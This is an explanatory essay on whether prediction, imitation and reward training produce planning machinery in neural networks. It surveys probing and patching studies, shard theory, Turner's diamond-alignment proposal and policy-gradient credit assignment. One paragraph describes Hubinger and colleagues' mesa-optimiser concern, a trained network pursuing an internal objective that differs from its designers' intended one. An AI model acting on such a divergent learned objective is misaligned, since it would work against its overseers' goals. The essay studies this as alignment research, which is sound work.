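# How planning subroutines are learned from prediction and imitation and strengthened by reward

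## What counts as planning inside a trained network

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing an action by forming possible sequences of future actions and judging their predicted consequences at the time of decision. Engineers have mostly given agents this ability by writing a search procedure for them. Some researchers, including proponents of shard theory, claim that training can produce it instead. They say that prediction and imitation leave pieces of planning machinery in a network, and that reward then strengthens the pieces that helped. Shard theory is the idea that past reward forms context-dependent influences on decisions. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) credits it to Quintin Pope and Alex Turner.

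A planning subroutine is a reusable computation inside a trained network that does part of planning, such as predicting an outcome or extending a path. We can't tell whether an agent has any just by watching it act, because a good set of habits can produce the same moves as a plan.

### An agent in a maze

Suppose an agent sees the map of a maze, with its own position marked, and can step up, down, left or right. Its policy is the mapping from what it observes to the probabilities of its actions. At a junction, the policy might give left a probability of 0.7 and right 0.3. Reward is a number that the designers attach to events, such as +1 for reaching the exit and a small penalty for every step. A world model is whatever in the agent predicts how its surroundings will change, for instance that a step left from its current square will hit a wall. It can be a separate module or part of the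 same network that produces the policy.

The network's behaviour depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, and the methods of training differ in the signal that adjusts them.

Self-supervised learning trains a network to predict parts of its training data, without labels or reward. Given video of people walking through mazes, a network could learn to predict each frame from the ones before it. To predict well, it must learn something about how walls stop movement, but the training signal doesn't mark the exit as a goal.

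Imitation learning trains a network to reproduce the actions of a human or machine demonstrator. For example, if a recording shows a person who knows a maze turning left at a junction, the training algorithm raises the probability that the network turns left there. The recording doesn't include the person's reasons for turning left.

Reinforcement learning makes actions followed by reward more likely. The agent wanders, at first mostly at random, until it finds the exit. This is a reward event, meaning that the agent receives reward and the algorithm updates the weights because of it. A common version, the policy gradient, raises the probability of actions in proportion to how much better than expected they turned out. If the agent usually needs thirty steps and this time took twelve, the update is large, and in the simplest form of the method it raises the probability of every action in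 that run, including the useless ones.

### Where prediction and imitation overlap

Suppose the maze recordings are text that describes the maze and then lists the demonstrator's moves, such as "left, left, up". When a language model learns to predict the next word in the list of moves, it is learning to predict the demonstrator's next action. This is imitation, and it is also self-supervised prediction because the text already contains the correct answers.

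Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, make the overlap exact. Behaviour cloning, the basic method of imitation learning, takes $n$ recorded sequences of $H$ steps each and picks the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log \pi_h\left(a_h^i \mid s_h^i\right),$$

the total log-probability of the actions $a$ that the demonstrator took in the states $s$. For text, let the state be the opening context $x$ plus everything written so far, $s_h=(x,a_{1:h-1})$, and let an action be the choice of the next token (a word or piece of a word). The formula is then the ordinary next-token objective. The "world" in this construction is trivial, since all it does is append the chosen token to the string. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) states the same equivalence for the pretraining of language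 models.

In robotics, prediction and imitation can still be trained separately. A robot can learn to predict its next camera image without being directly taught where to step, or learn to copy a demonstrator's movements without predicting any image. But text that mixes descriptions, moves and outcomes trains both at once, so researchers can seldom tell from an experiment on a language model whether a planning subroutine came from prediction or imitation.

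Neither objective specifies how the network reaches its answer. Rohatgi and colleagues restate an earlier guarantee for the case where the set of candidate policies $\Pi$ includes the demonstrator's own. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the squared Hellinger distance (a measure of the gap between two probability distributions) between the learner's sequences and the demonstrator's is at most $2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations. This bound shrinks with more demonstrations and does not depend on the length of the sequences. The guarantee covers only outputs, so a network could satisfy it by planning as the demonstrator did or by using reflexes that produce the same moves. If no candidate matches the demonstrator, small errors can accumulate with the length of the sequence, as when a car trained by imitation slowly drifts off the road.

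### Designed planners and model-free agents

Some agents clearly plan, because search is written into their code. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, learns a world model and runs Monte Carlo tree search on it, growing a tree of possible move sequences and directing more effort to the promising branches. The designers of a model-free agent give it no separate world model or search procedure. Its network takes in an observation, such as a map of a maze, and outputs action probabilities, so any planning has to happen in the network's ordinary computation. The term "model-free" describes the agent's design, and the network may still have formed a world model of its own.

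Reinforcement-learning researchers had usually defined decision-time planning as the use of an explicit world model, which excludes model-free agents regardless of what they compute internally. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025), which reports planning in a model-free agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, drops that requirement and keeps the rest of the definition. An agent plans, in this sense, if it forms plans, meaning sequences of potential future actions, if it evaluates them by predicting their consequences by any method, and if the plans influence what it does.

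In the maze, forming a plan means that the network represents "left, up, up, exit" before the agent moves. Evaluation means that the network also represents that the right-hand corridor is a dead end. Influence means that the agent steps left because of this plan and evaluation, and would have stepped elsewhere if the plan had been different.

Bush and colleagues point out that classical AI and neuroscience define planning in much the same way. Their account deliberately excludes "background planning", where an algorithm uses a world model during training to improve the policy. An agent that rehearsed routes in a simulator and now follows them by habit is therefore not planning as it walks.

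### Reflexes, correlates and single lines

A walker can get out of many mazes by keeping one hand on the right-hand wall. Each step depends only on the nearby walls, so the walker doesn't need to consider where later steps lead. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this kind of rule from look-ahead in chess. A network might play the same knight fork, an attack on two pieces at once, either because the current position matches a familiar pattern or because it has computed the next few moves and found that they win.

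A network can also carry information about its own future without planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives a very simple example, a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. An observer could probably read many of its future outputs from its internal state. The next ten steps of an agent in a corridor without side passages are also predictable, because the agent has nothing to decide.

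Look-ahead is harder to separate from planning. It means using information about future moves to choose the present one, and it becomes search when the network compares several sequences of moves. If an agent's network traces the left-hand corridor to the exit and the agent then steps left, it has looked ahead. Whether it evaluated anything depends on what it would have done if the corridor had been blocked. Bush and colleagues make this distinction when they say that the chess work of Jenner and colleagues gives evidence of look-ahead but does not examine a wider capacity to plan. Jenner and colleagues claim look-ahead only for certain board positions, since even human players judge many positions without calculating.

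Language model researchers often use "planning" to mean something closer to look-ahead. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) contrasts two ways to finish a rhyming couplet. A model can improvise, writing word by word and choosing a rhyme only at the end, or it can choose the rhyme early and write the preceding words to fit it. Hanna and Ameisen define the second case by two causal conditions. An internal representation of a later token must cause the model to produce that token (forward planning) and to produce a context into which the token fits (backward planning). In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent Austin at the word "Texas", and removing that representation may prevent the answer, which would satisfy the forward condition. But the model would very likely have produced "is" anyway, so the backward condition fails.

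These conditions set a strict requirement for causation, but a model can meet both with a single target word that it never compares with another. Under the three conditions of Bush and colleagues, that shows that a plan influences the output, but not that the model evaluates plans.

### Reading a plan with a probe

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a chosen quantity from a network's internal activations, the numbers that its units take on for a given input. For each possible answer $k$, the probe computes a score $l_k = w_k^{\top} g$, where $g$ is the list of activations and $w_k$ is a list of learned weights, and it picks the answer with the highest score. In the maze, the probe might predict whether the agent will later step on each square and from which side. Because the right answers are known only once a run is finished, the researcher lets the agent complete many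 mazes, labels the squares, and trains the probe on activations from earlier in each run.

A probe's success means little without a baseline, because the map already contains a good deal of information about the best route and the probe might compute the route itself. Bush and colleagues therefore trained matching probes on the raw observation and measured how much better the probes trained on the agent's activations did. They also kept the probes small (160 parameters for those that read a single square) and scored them by macro F1, which gives each possible answer equal weight. With plain accuracy, a probe that always answered "never" would score well because the agent never visits most squares.

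A probe for whole plans needs more care. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns against decoders that predict one move at a time from their own earlier predictions, because predicting "left" makes some next moves likelier than others, and the decoder can then produce a plausible route that the network never encoded. Its remedy is to predict all the moves at once. Random guessing among four directions gets the first $N$ moves right with probability $0.25^N$, which is less than one in a thousand for five moves. A checklist for emergent planning in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) adds that the probe should recover several future steps. This is sensible because every agent must encode its next action somewhere.

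A failed probe rules out one guess about the format of a plan but leaves other formats open. When Bush and colleagues probed for the action their agent would take one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on up to ten, the results were only slightly better than the raw-input baseline. They concluded that the agent did not store its plan as a timed list of moves, although other probes could read the plan square by square.

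A probe cannot show that the network uses the information the probe detects. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested whether it does, using rhyming couplets in three families of open language models. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the coming rhyme from activations at the line break, before the second line began. They then replaced those activations, across all layers, with activations from a prompt that called for a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 67% of completions in Gemma-3-27B, 2% in Llama-3.1-70B, and no more than 7% in any other model they tried. The other models still drew the rhyme from the last word of the first line. Ma and Rui suggest that the probe may succeed in these models because the line break accumulates information from the rhyme word through attention, even if no later computation uses it.

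A probe can also rely on the wrong part of a network. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reports that earlier probes of a Sokoban network put weight both on the channels that carry the agent's path and on channels that merely correlate with it. Interventions based on those probes had weaker effects than interventions on the path channels.

### Changing what is inside

Activation patching, the method behind the couplet result, replaces part of a network's activations with those from another input to test whether the output depends on them. Ablation removes that part, usually by setting it to zero. In the maze example, the two inputs could be maps that differ only by a wall far from the agent that closes the left-hand route. A researcher runs the network on the open map and, at one location in the network, copies in the activations from the closed map. If the agent now turns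 right, that location carried information about the distant wall, and the agent's choice depended on it.

What a patch can reveal depends heavily on the second input. Jenner and colleagues note that a very different chess position would alter activations all over the network and reveal nothing specific about look-ahead. So they generated many small changes to a position and kept those that strongly affected their network's preferred move but had little effect on a weaker network. The patch then isolates what the stronger network computes and the weaker one misses. Researchers also need to check that the effect isn't just the result of damaging the network's computation. When Ma and Rui repeated their swap at the rhyme word using zeros, or activations from an unrelated sentence about the weather, the other rhyme almost never appeared.

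Patching identifies information that the output depends on, but it does not establish whether the network compared one route with another. Null results can also mislead. In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui saw no measurable effect from replacing any single attention head (one of the parallel units that move information between positions), but replacing five together redirected many of the rhymes. Ma and Rui also leave open whether the model ordinarily uses the representation at the line break or responds to one there only when an experimenter has inserted it. Ablation helps answer this question because it removes what the network itself produced.

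In steering, researchers go further and insert a plan of their choosing. Bush and colleagues added a probe's weights $w_k$ to the activations $g$ for a square, giving $g' = g + w_k$. Where the agent had a short route and a long one, they marked squares on the short route as "never" and the first square of the long route with the direction of travel, then checked whether the agent took the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size. Adding a small vector changes nothing, and adding a very large one pushes the activations outside the range in which the network works normally.

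Steering is evidence of a plan only if it changes behavior well beyond the next step, because forcing the output "left" would turn the agent even if it had no plan. Reading the plan out again after steering is a useful check, since a changed plan should rearrange the later steps too. But a network that followed any path written into it, good or bad, would still pass these tests.

### Time to think, and the problem of evaluation

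The remaining test gives the agent extra computation before it acts. Bush and colleagues held their agent still for the first five steps of a puzzle, which gave its network fifteen extra passes, three per step. If the agent then solves puzzles it would otherwise fail, it must be doing something useful with the time. But this evidence is behavioural, and mechanisms other than planning might produce it. Probing the network at every pass gives stronger evidence, because if the network is building a plan, the probe should predict the agent's eventual route more accurately with each pass. The test also requires a network that can run for longer. The chess network that Jenner and colleagues study makes only one pass per position, so the absence of a gain shouldn't count as evidence that it doesn't plan.

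These methods test the evaluation condition less directly than the others. The checklist in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* requires an agent to revise its plan when the current route is infeasible or inferior. Bush and colleagues describe examples of such revision, in which the decoded plan starts along an obvious route and then switches to a better one. They call this evidence qualitative, and it is weaker than their evidence that plans exist and influence action. The distant wall in the maze is closer to a controlled test because it changes where a route leads without changing anything near the agent. A reflex tuned to that particular wall could still produce the same result, so the test needs many mazes with walls in unfamiliar places.

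### Four links to test

The claim that training assembles a planner combines four statements, and any of them could fail while the others hold.

1. **Prediction supplies useful machinery.** A network trained only to predict should contain computations, such as forecasting the result of a move, that a choice of action could draw on. Patching or ablation has to show that its predictions depend on them.
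2. **Imitation supplies planning subroutines.** Copying a planner's moves should leave the network with some of the planning as well as the habits. The test is how it handles positions where habit and calculation recommend different moves.
3. **Reward strengthens them.** Researchers should be able to find a subroutine before reinforcement learning begins and find the same one, with more influence over the output, afterwards. If it appears only afterwards, reward may have built it from scratch. An agent that merely scores higher may have acquired better reflexes.
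4. **The result governs behaviour.** Changing the plan should change what the agent does, over many steps and in the situations where planning is supposed to matter. A subroutine can survive training, and even produce a correct plan, while some other part of the network settles the action.

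## How prediction, imitation and reward are supposed to produce a planner

The claim that training assembles a planner comes mainly from two 2022 essays, though planning is a side topic in both. *The shard theory of human values*, by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, explains how people come to want things. *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, by Turner (TurnTrout), describes how ordinary training methods might make an AI care about diamonds. AXRP (2023), a podcast that interviewed Pope, describes shard theory as a perspective on what AI training and human learning within a lifetime have in common. Turner guesses that the theory applies to artificial networks as well as brains, but he calls this a question for experiments.

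### The infant and the juice

Pope and Turner assume that most of the cortex starts out with random connections, and that the brain learns to predict its inputs and also learns from reward. According to David Udell's overview *Shard Theory* (2022), a newborn's actions are random at first, apart from some brainstem reflexes. Eventually the baby gets a lollipop onto its tongue, and the sugar activates reward circuitry that is hardwired by the genome.

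Credit assignment then determines which recent computations the reward strengthens. In shard theory, reward can strengthen thoughts as well as movements. In CHAI's example, a person's reward circuitry responds to a friend's smile, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to tell a joke. If reward can strengthen a thought, it could presumably strengthen a step of planning too.

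In the essay's main example, an infant first acquires a reflex to grab and drink any juice in front of it. Meanwhile, predictive learning builds a rough world model, so the infant can represent juice that is within reach but out of sight. One day the infant happens to turn around, sees the juice, and grabs and drinks it by reflex. The reward strengthens the grabbing again, and also strengthens turning around when the infant's world model places juice behind it. After many repetitions, concepts such as "the juice is behind me" become connected to the movements that led to reward.

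To explain planning, Pope and Turner imagine rules such as "execute a motor command if the brain predicts that it will bring a juice pouch into view." Reward would reinforce such rules when they help to get juice. They think the brain can learn these rules because it built most of the machinery earlier, when it learned to predict the consequences of its motor commands, so reward only has to connect a prediction to an action.

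This rule improves on the habit of turning around. The habit specifies one movement, whereas a general form of the rule could select any movement whose effects the infant can predict, including one that has never earned a reward. But the rule uses predictions only one movement ahead, and it doesn't compare two ways of reaching the juice. A planner would have to predict what would follow from each predicted outcome, then rank the resulting sequences of movements. Pope and Turner say the brain learns "a crude planning algorithm" at this point, but they don't derive those further steps.

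An infant that turned toward the juice, then toward a friendly adult, then back to the juice would get neither, so learning should penalise this dithering. Pope and Turner describe the process that settles such conflicts between shards as bidding. When the juice shard is active, it raises the probability of plans that the world model predicts will lead to juice, and other shards do the same for their own outcomes. The shards therefore evaluate plans and the world model predicts their results, but some other process has to propose the plans. Imitation plays no part in the infant's progress.

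### The diamond story

Turner's diamond story adds imitation to the training, which has three stages. First, a large network learns concepts and learns to predict the world through self-supervised learning on several kinds of data. In the second stage, engineers add an output for actions and a recurrent state, which is a memory that carries over from one step to the next. They train the network to copy people controlling a simulated body, some of whom walk toward diamonds because they want them, and then move the network to a real robot. Turner expects this imitation stage to need relatively few demonstrations because the network has already learned to represent so much of what it sees. In the last stage, engineers reward the robot for getting near diamonds and use a policy gradient to update the network.

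Reward training starts with simple choices. The robot gets a reward for approaching a diamond and a penalty for approaching a sapphire, five chairs, or a shiny white object that isn't a diamond. Turner expects this training to produce a reflex, "if there is a diamond nearby, approach it", because the network already has a concept of a diamond and can approach things. The tasks then get harder and include simulated chess games and real mazes, always with a diamond and a reward at the end. The engineers never reset the robot's memory between tasks, and prediction training continues throughout.

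Turner leaves open when the agent learns to plan. To the extent that it hasn't already learned planning subroutines from prediction and imitation, he expects it to learn them shortly after the diamond reflex forms. The subroutines may therefore exist before any reward arrives, in which case reward gives them more control. Or reward training may create them, with prediction and imitation contributing only the concepts and movements that go into them. Turner doesn't need to choose between these possibilities, since his story is about what the finished agent wants. But only the first fits the claim that reward strengthens planning machinery already in the network.

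Later in Turner's story, the agent has what he calls an internal API for planning. (In software, an API is a fixed way for one program to call on another.) The agent starts with a fragment of a plan, its world model predicts the consequences, and the active shards revise the fragment or bid for and against it. Turner compares this with imagining that he stays in his room, changing that to a trip to the kitchen, predicting what would follow, and adding more actions. Because all the shards can use this machinery, the agent can choose plans unlike any it has been rewarded for, though past reward still shapes how it judges them.

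Turner says he invented many of the details of this account and expects many of them to be wrong. He also considers language modelling with written-out reasoning a more likely route to general AI than reinforcement learning.

The idea that training might produce a planner nobody wrote is older than shard theory. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues use the term "mesa-optimiser" for a trained network that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the network. They argue that training on varied tasks may favour search, because a short search procedure can replace a long list of rules and handle cases that the list leaves out. They mainly worry that the network's objective may differ from the one its designers trained it on. Their argument doesn't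 require prediction or imitation to come first. It also centres on an optimiser with its own objective, whereas Pope and Turner expect many context-dependent influences that share planning machinery.

### Would the agent learn to think?

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubted that the diamond story would produce a general thinker. He argued that training only on diamonds would produce an unintelligent robot that steers toward diamonds. If the designers add environments where the agent has to think to succeed, he argued, the new rewards will promote other internal goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently.

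Turner replied that his curriculum already includes tasks that require thought, such as self-play chess and increasingly difficult mazes. The designers could put a diamond at the end of any task that has a clear finish and plenty of room for skill. He agreed that the agent would also develop goals unrelated to diamonds, but didn't think this would undermine his account.

He also used an analogy to explain how the agent might surpass the people it copied. Simple linear formulas often predict better than human experts do, even when both use the same features, such as a patient's weight. A common explanation is that experts are good at choosing features but bad at deciding how much each should count. Turner suggested that prediction and imitation might similarly give a network sophisticated subroutines for perception, prediction and action. Reward could then rearrange and reweight them, so that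 the agent used each one in the right situations and did better than its demonstrators.

The analogy gives much better support to the idea that reward reweights a planner's parts than to the idea that it rearranges them. In a linear formula, only the coefficients of the features change, but a planner is more than a weighted sum of its parts because the output of one part has to become the input of another. Researchers have since trained navigation and robot agents with imitation followed by reward, but the learning rule is enough to show what each kind of change would require.

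### What a policy gradient strengthens

Let $\theta$ stand for the network's weights and $J(\theta)$ for the average reward that the agent collects. For runs of $T$ steps, the policy gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat{A}_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t)\right].$$

Here $o_t$ is what the agent has observed by step $t$, and $a_t$ is the action it took. The advantage $\hat{A}_t$ estimates how much better than expected things turned out after that action. Moving the weights a small distance in the direction $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t)$ makes that action more likely. The algorithm averages over a batch of runs and takes a small step.

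The formula contains no term for planning. Reward can reach a subroutine only through the subroutine's effect on what the agent does. Suppose a subroutine writes a number $h$ into the network's activations, and $w$ is a weight inside the subroutine that affects the action only through $h$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial\log\pi_\theta}{\partial w}=\frac{\partial\log\pi_\theta}{\partial h}\cdot\frac{\partial h}{\partial w}.$$

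If the action probabilities don't depend on $h$, the first factor is zero and reward leaves $w$ unchanged. A network could therefore predict the result of every move perfectly and still gain no planning ability from a reward event if its predictions didn't affect its choice of action.

A toy model makes the idea of strengthening more precise. Suppose an agent handles each task by picking one subroutine from a fixed list. It picks subroutine $k$ with probability $g_k$ and then succeeds with probability $p_k$. Success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns nothing, so the average reward is $J=\sum_k g_k p_k$. The probabilities come from a softmax,

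$$g_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

where the adjustable score $z_k$ is the logit of subroutine $k$. Raising $z_k$ increases $g_k$ at the rate $g_k(1-g_k)$ and reduces every other $g_j$ at the rate $g_jg_k$. Adding up the effects on $J$ gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_k}=g_kp_k-g_k\sum_j g_jp_j=g_k(p_k-J).$$

Reward strengthens a subroutine by an amount that depends on how much better than average the subroutine performs and how often the agent already uses it.

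In this example, the list contains a planner that succeeds 90% of the time and a reflex that succeeds 30% of the time. The last column of the table is calculated assuming many small, exact gradient steps, which make the planner's share $g$ grow at a rate proportional to $1.2\,g^2(1-g)^2$.

| Planner's initial share | Average success $J$ | Gradient on the planner's logit | Relative time until the agent uses the planner half the time |
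|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.054 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.3006 | about 0.0006 | about 76 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0 | never |

The planner is equally good in the first two rows, but the initial push is 90 times weaker in the second. Real training is noisier than this because it estimates the gradient from a sample of attempts. With an initial share of 0.001, there is about a 37% chance that no attempt in a batch of 1,000 uses the planner. In the comments on his post, TurnTrout similarly argues that the rewards reinforcement learning can learn from generally depend on what the agent happens to try, so it doesn't simply find policies that earn more and more reward.

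The last row, with a probability of exactly zero, represents a planner that the network doesn't have, because a softmax with finite logits always gives a probability above zero. This is why pretraining could matter so much to the argument. If imitation raises the planner's share from 0.001 to 0.1, the planner itself is no better, but reward can now strengthen it within a reasonable number of attempts.

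### Selecting, modifying and composing

The toy model covers only selection, in which the agent changes how often it uses each subroutine while the list of subroutines and their success rates stay fixed. Training can also raise a subroutine's success rate $p_k$ by changing the weights inside it. Since $\partial J/\partial p_k=g_k$, the pressure to do this is proportional to how often the agent uses the subroutine. If the agent uses a planner in one attempt in ten, the pressure to improve it is 100 times stronger than if the agent uses it in one attempt in a thousand.

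Earlier training also affects which changes a network learns easily. Turner cites the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a weight update made for one input changes a network's outputs for other inputs. He takes it to imply that a network learns fastest along dimensions of behaviour similar to those it has already acquired, which is part of why he expects reward to build on an existing concept such as "diamond". By the same reasoning, a network that can already predict the results of moves should more easily learn a rule that uses those predictions.

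Composition joins subroutines so that the output of one feeds into another. In a maze, a habit might output "go left", a predictor might take that move and output "dead end", and a third computation might use that prediction to rule out the move. None of the three is a planner by itself. Composing them would add a new entry to the toy model's list, and the formula doesn't describe how new entries arise.

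A small change to the model shows why a planner made of separate parts may be harder to reinforce. Suppose a proposer and a checker switch on independently, with probabilities $a$ and $b$. The agent succeeds 90% of the time when both are on and 30% of the time otherwise, so $J=0.3+0.6ab$. The gradient on the proposer's logit is then $0.6\,ab(1-a)$. When both probabilities are 0.1, this is 0.0054, a tenth of the gradient for a complete planner that switches on with probability 0.1. If the planner also needed a third part that was on a tenth of the time, the gradient would be ten times smaller again.

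The difficulty shrinks if each part is useful before the others are in place. The infant's juice rule, for example, brings in juice without any longer chain of predictions. Looking two moves ahead may then earn more reward than looking one move ahead, and so on. Pope and Turner's account depends on such a path existing, with some reward at each stage.

If reward training composes a planner from parts that already exist, a researcher who finds the planner only after training may wrongly conclude that reward built it from nothing. A similar ambiguity affects the dispute over whether reward gives language models new abilities. To settle such questions, researchers would need to look for the parts before reward training, as well as for the finished planner.

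### The missing middle

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, pointed out the same gap in a comment under TurnTrout's post. He wrote that shard theory begins with very simple rules such as "if there is a diamond nearby, go to it" and ends with competing shards that have their own beliefs and desires and negotiate with one another. He asked what happens in between. Researchers already expected advanced AI to start as a crude bag of heuristics and end up as a rational agent, but they didn't know how it would get from one to the other. In his view, shard theory reproduces that mystery on a smaller scale, within the agent.

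Turner answered that the hole was somewhat smaller than Kokotajlo thought "but still substantial", and quoted the passage about the infant and the juice. He also said he was writing pseudocode for how shards might plan reflectively. He doubted that shards were best modelled as rational agents, but was unsure in what ways they were like agents.

The juice passage explains how a prediction could start to influence an action, but not how a network would keep a predicted state in memory, predict again from there, keep two candidate routes apart or decide when to stop. In the diamond story, the shards share one planner. This removes one of Kokotajlo's worries, since each shard no longer needs its own. But neither essay gives a learning process that would produce the shared planner, so this part of the theory still needs to be worked out.

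### Which subroutine gets the credit?

Leon Lang raised a further problem while trying to make the diamond proposal precise. He wrote a simple version of shard theory as a formula in which each shard $i$ has an activation strength $\alpha_i(o)$, which depends on the observation, and assigns a score $f_i(o,a)$ to every action. The agent's policy is

$$\pi(a\mid o)=\operatorname{softmax}_a\Big(\sum_i\alpha_i(o)\,f_i(o,a)\Big).$$

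Suppose the diamond shard is strong in almost every situation and the agent now has to learn to solve mazes. Training might extend the diamond shard to handle mazes. Or it might weaken the diamond shard in mazes and let a new, specialised shard handle them, for instance because it is difficult to add more behaviour to an already complicated shard. Lang wrote that if the second outcome happened often enough, the diamond shard might eventually lose all its influence.

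Turner didn't find that mechanism especially plausible, but he accepted that the diamond shard could lose influence somehow. He expected the agent to develop some maze-solving shards that were active when the diamond shard wasn't. He saw how much influence each would have as a quantitative question. He pointed out that people can take up a fun new activity without losing the other things they value.

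Lang's formula also gives a more general answer about credit. Differentiating it shows how the probability of a chosen action changes with the strength of a shard:

$$\frac{\partial\log\pi(a\mid o)}{\partial\alpha_i}=f_i(o,a)-\sum_b\pi(b\mid o)\,f_i(o,b).$$

When an action turns out better than expected, the update strengthens every shard that scored this action above its own average score, whatever the reason for the score. If a reflex and a planner both recommend going left, with identical scores, and left leads to the exit, they receive the same credit even though only the planner predicted the exit. To favour the planner, training has to include enough situations where the two recommend different moves and the planner's move is better. Turner's increasingly hard mazes might provide these situations, but an easy curriculum could leave the reflex controlling behaviour.

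In the toy model, the ratio between the shares of two subroutines is $e^{z_1-z_2}$, so if training raises one logit steadily faster than the other, the ratio grows exponentially. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argued in the comments on the diamond post that shards which fit the rewarded behaviour better would gain weight exponentially. Turner had imagined a looser mixture in which many shards kept some influence. Wentworth later said that his argument didn't depend much on the growth being exponential. If the growth is exponential, a planner with a slight advantage could take over almost completely, but so could a reflex that happens to do slightly better on the training tasks.

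Lang and Turner also disagreed about why a useful concept would survive reward training. Turner thought the policy gradient would credit the circuit that recognises diamonds and so keep it in the network's weights. Lang had assumed the circuit would remain because it helped the network predict the world. Both explanations could be true in the diamond story, where prediction training never stops. If an agent stops learning to predict once the rewards begin, prediction training no longer protects a planning subroutine that rarely affects the action, and other updates might gradually overwrite it.

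A commenter asked whether a robot that learned from rewards in the real world would fall behind agents trained mainly in simulation. Turner conceded that, on a similar computing budget, an actor-critic method in simulation (a policy-gradient method that also learns to estimate future reward) could probably reach superintelligence sooner. He also told Soares that his way of recombining subroutines needed a lot of experience, and that he had tried to tell any story with the right outcome rather than an efficient one. In the diamond story, Turner therefore argues only that this route is possible, and engineers who want a capable agent may well choose a faster one.

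### Is the brain's planner built in?

The infant story assumes that the brain has to learn to plan. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to learn about AI safety, gives the brain's architecture a larger role. Like the shard theorists, he thinks that the cortex learns its contents from scratch, and Turner has said that shard theory inherits an enormous amount from Byrnes's picture of the brain.

In Byrnes's model, though, reward doesn't have to assemble a loop for proposing and evaluating thoughts, because the brain comes with one. The cortex generates a thought, which may be a plan such as "I'll go to the kitchen". Other circuits learn to predict what the thought would mean for innate concerns such as food and pain. The hypothalamus and brainstem, whose wiring is largely innate, use these predictions to evaluate the thought, and the brain then keeps it or moves on to another. The brain learns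 the concepts and predictions from experience.

Reward in standard machine learning usually depends on states and actions, but in Byrnes's account the brain's reward can also depend directly on what an animal imagines or intends to do. The animal can therefore reject a bad plan before trying it.

Byrnes has used an experiment on rats to argue for this. The rats had learned to avoid a lever that they associated with unpleasantly strong salt water. When the experimenters severely deprived them of salt, they approached the lever immediately, before they had tasted salt in that state. Past reward for approaching the lever can't explain this, because there had been none. An innate system that judged the predicted taste according to the body's current needs could explain it. But approaching a lever is a simple act, and the result doesn't show that the rats compared sequences of actions. It is better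 evidence for a built-in method of evaluation than for a complete built-in planner.

A built-in loop is compatible with learning everything else. A comment under *The heritability of human values* gives the example of a convolutional network, which processes images by applying the same filters across the whole picture. Its designers chose that architecture, but if its weights start out random, it still learns from scratch in the commenter's sense. The disagreement with Pope and Turner is therefore fairly narrow. It is about whether reward has to connect predictions to actions, or whether the genome already does and experience only supplies the content.

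The two positions are compatible. The brain might have wiring that makes planning circuits easy to form, while a sufficiently large network might form them without that wiring. In that case, evidence that animals have an innate loop would weaken the infant story as an account of the brain, but it would not rule out the diamond story for an artificial agent.

*social agency* rejects the premise that low-level reflexes generalise into heuristics, which then generalise into a planning algorithm. It attributes this premise to shard theorists and, as a guess, to Byrnes too. It proposes instead that people learn much of their apparent planning socially. Someone who gets hungry and goes to find food may be following an association learned from others, with little or no search through a world model. If so, learning from other people accounts for much of what the infant story explains by prediction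 and reward.

Garibbo (2025) proposes MuZero, a system with a built-in planner, as a model of human planning, partly because its separate modules may parallel the division of labour in the brain and partly because it combines quick, intuitive choices with slower search. Garibbo uses it to account for the difficulties that people with prefrontal or cerebellar deficits have with a tower puzzle. A good fit would make a modular planner in the brain plausible, but it wouldn't show where the modules came from. The genome might have specified them, or a brain that started with much less structure might have developed them through learning.

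## Planning ahead in networks trained to predict text

If prediction alone produces planning machinery, researchers should be able to find it in base models, which are language models trained only to predict text. People often plan what they write, so a base model also learns to imitate planners, but it has received no reward. Many of the best-known experiments use models further trained with instruction tuning (training on requests paired with good replies) and often with reward, so those experiments can't isolate what prediction contributes.

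### Why prediction can reward work on later words

Training a language model to predict the next token can also teach it to compute information that helps it predict later tokens. The training loss at each position measures only how well the model predicted the next token, but in a transformer, the standard design for language models, each position can use activations from earlier positions through attention. If a computation at the third token improves the prediction at the ninth, the weight update from the loss at the ninth strengthens that computation.

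Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write this out. Let $\ell_j$ be the expected loss at position $j$, and let $\theta_i$ be the copy of the weights that the network uses at position $i$. All the copies are equal to the same $\theta$, so the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell=\sum_{i}\sum_{j\ge i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell_j.$$

The terms with $j=i$ improve the current prediction, while those with $j>i$ adjust the computation at position $i$ to improve later predictions. The $j>i$ terms can produce what Wu and colleagues call pre-caching, where the network computes something that doesn't help the current prediction but will help later ones.

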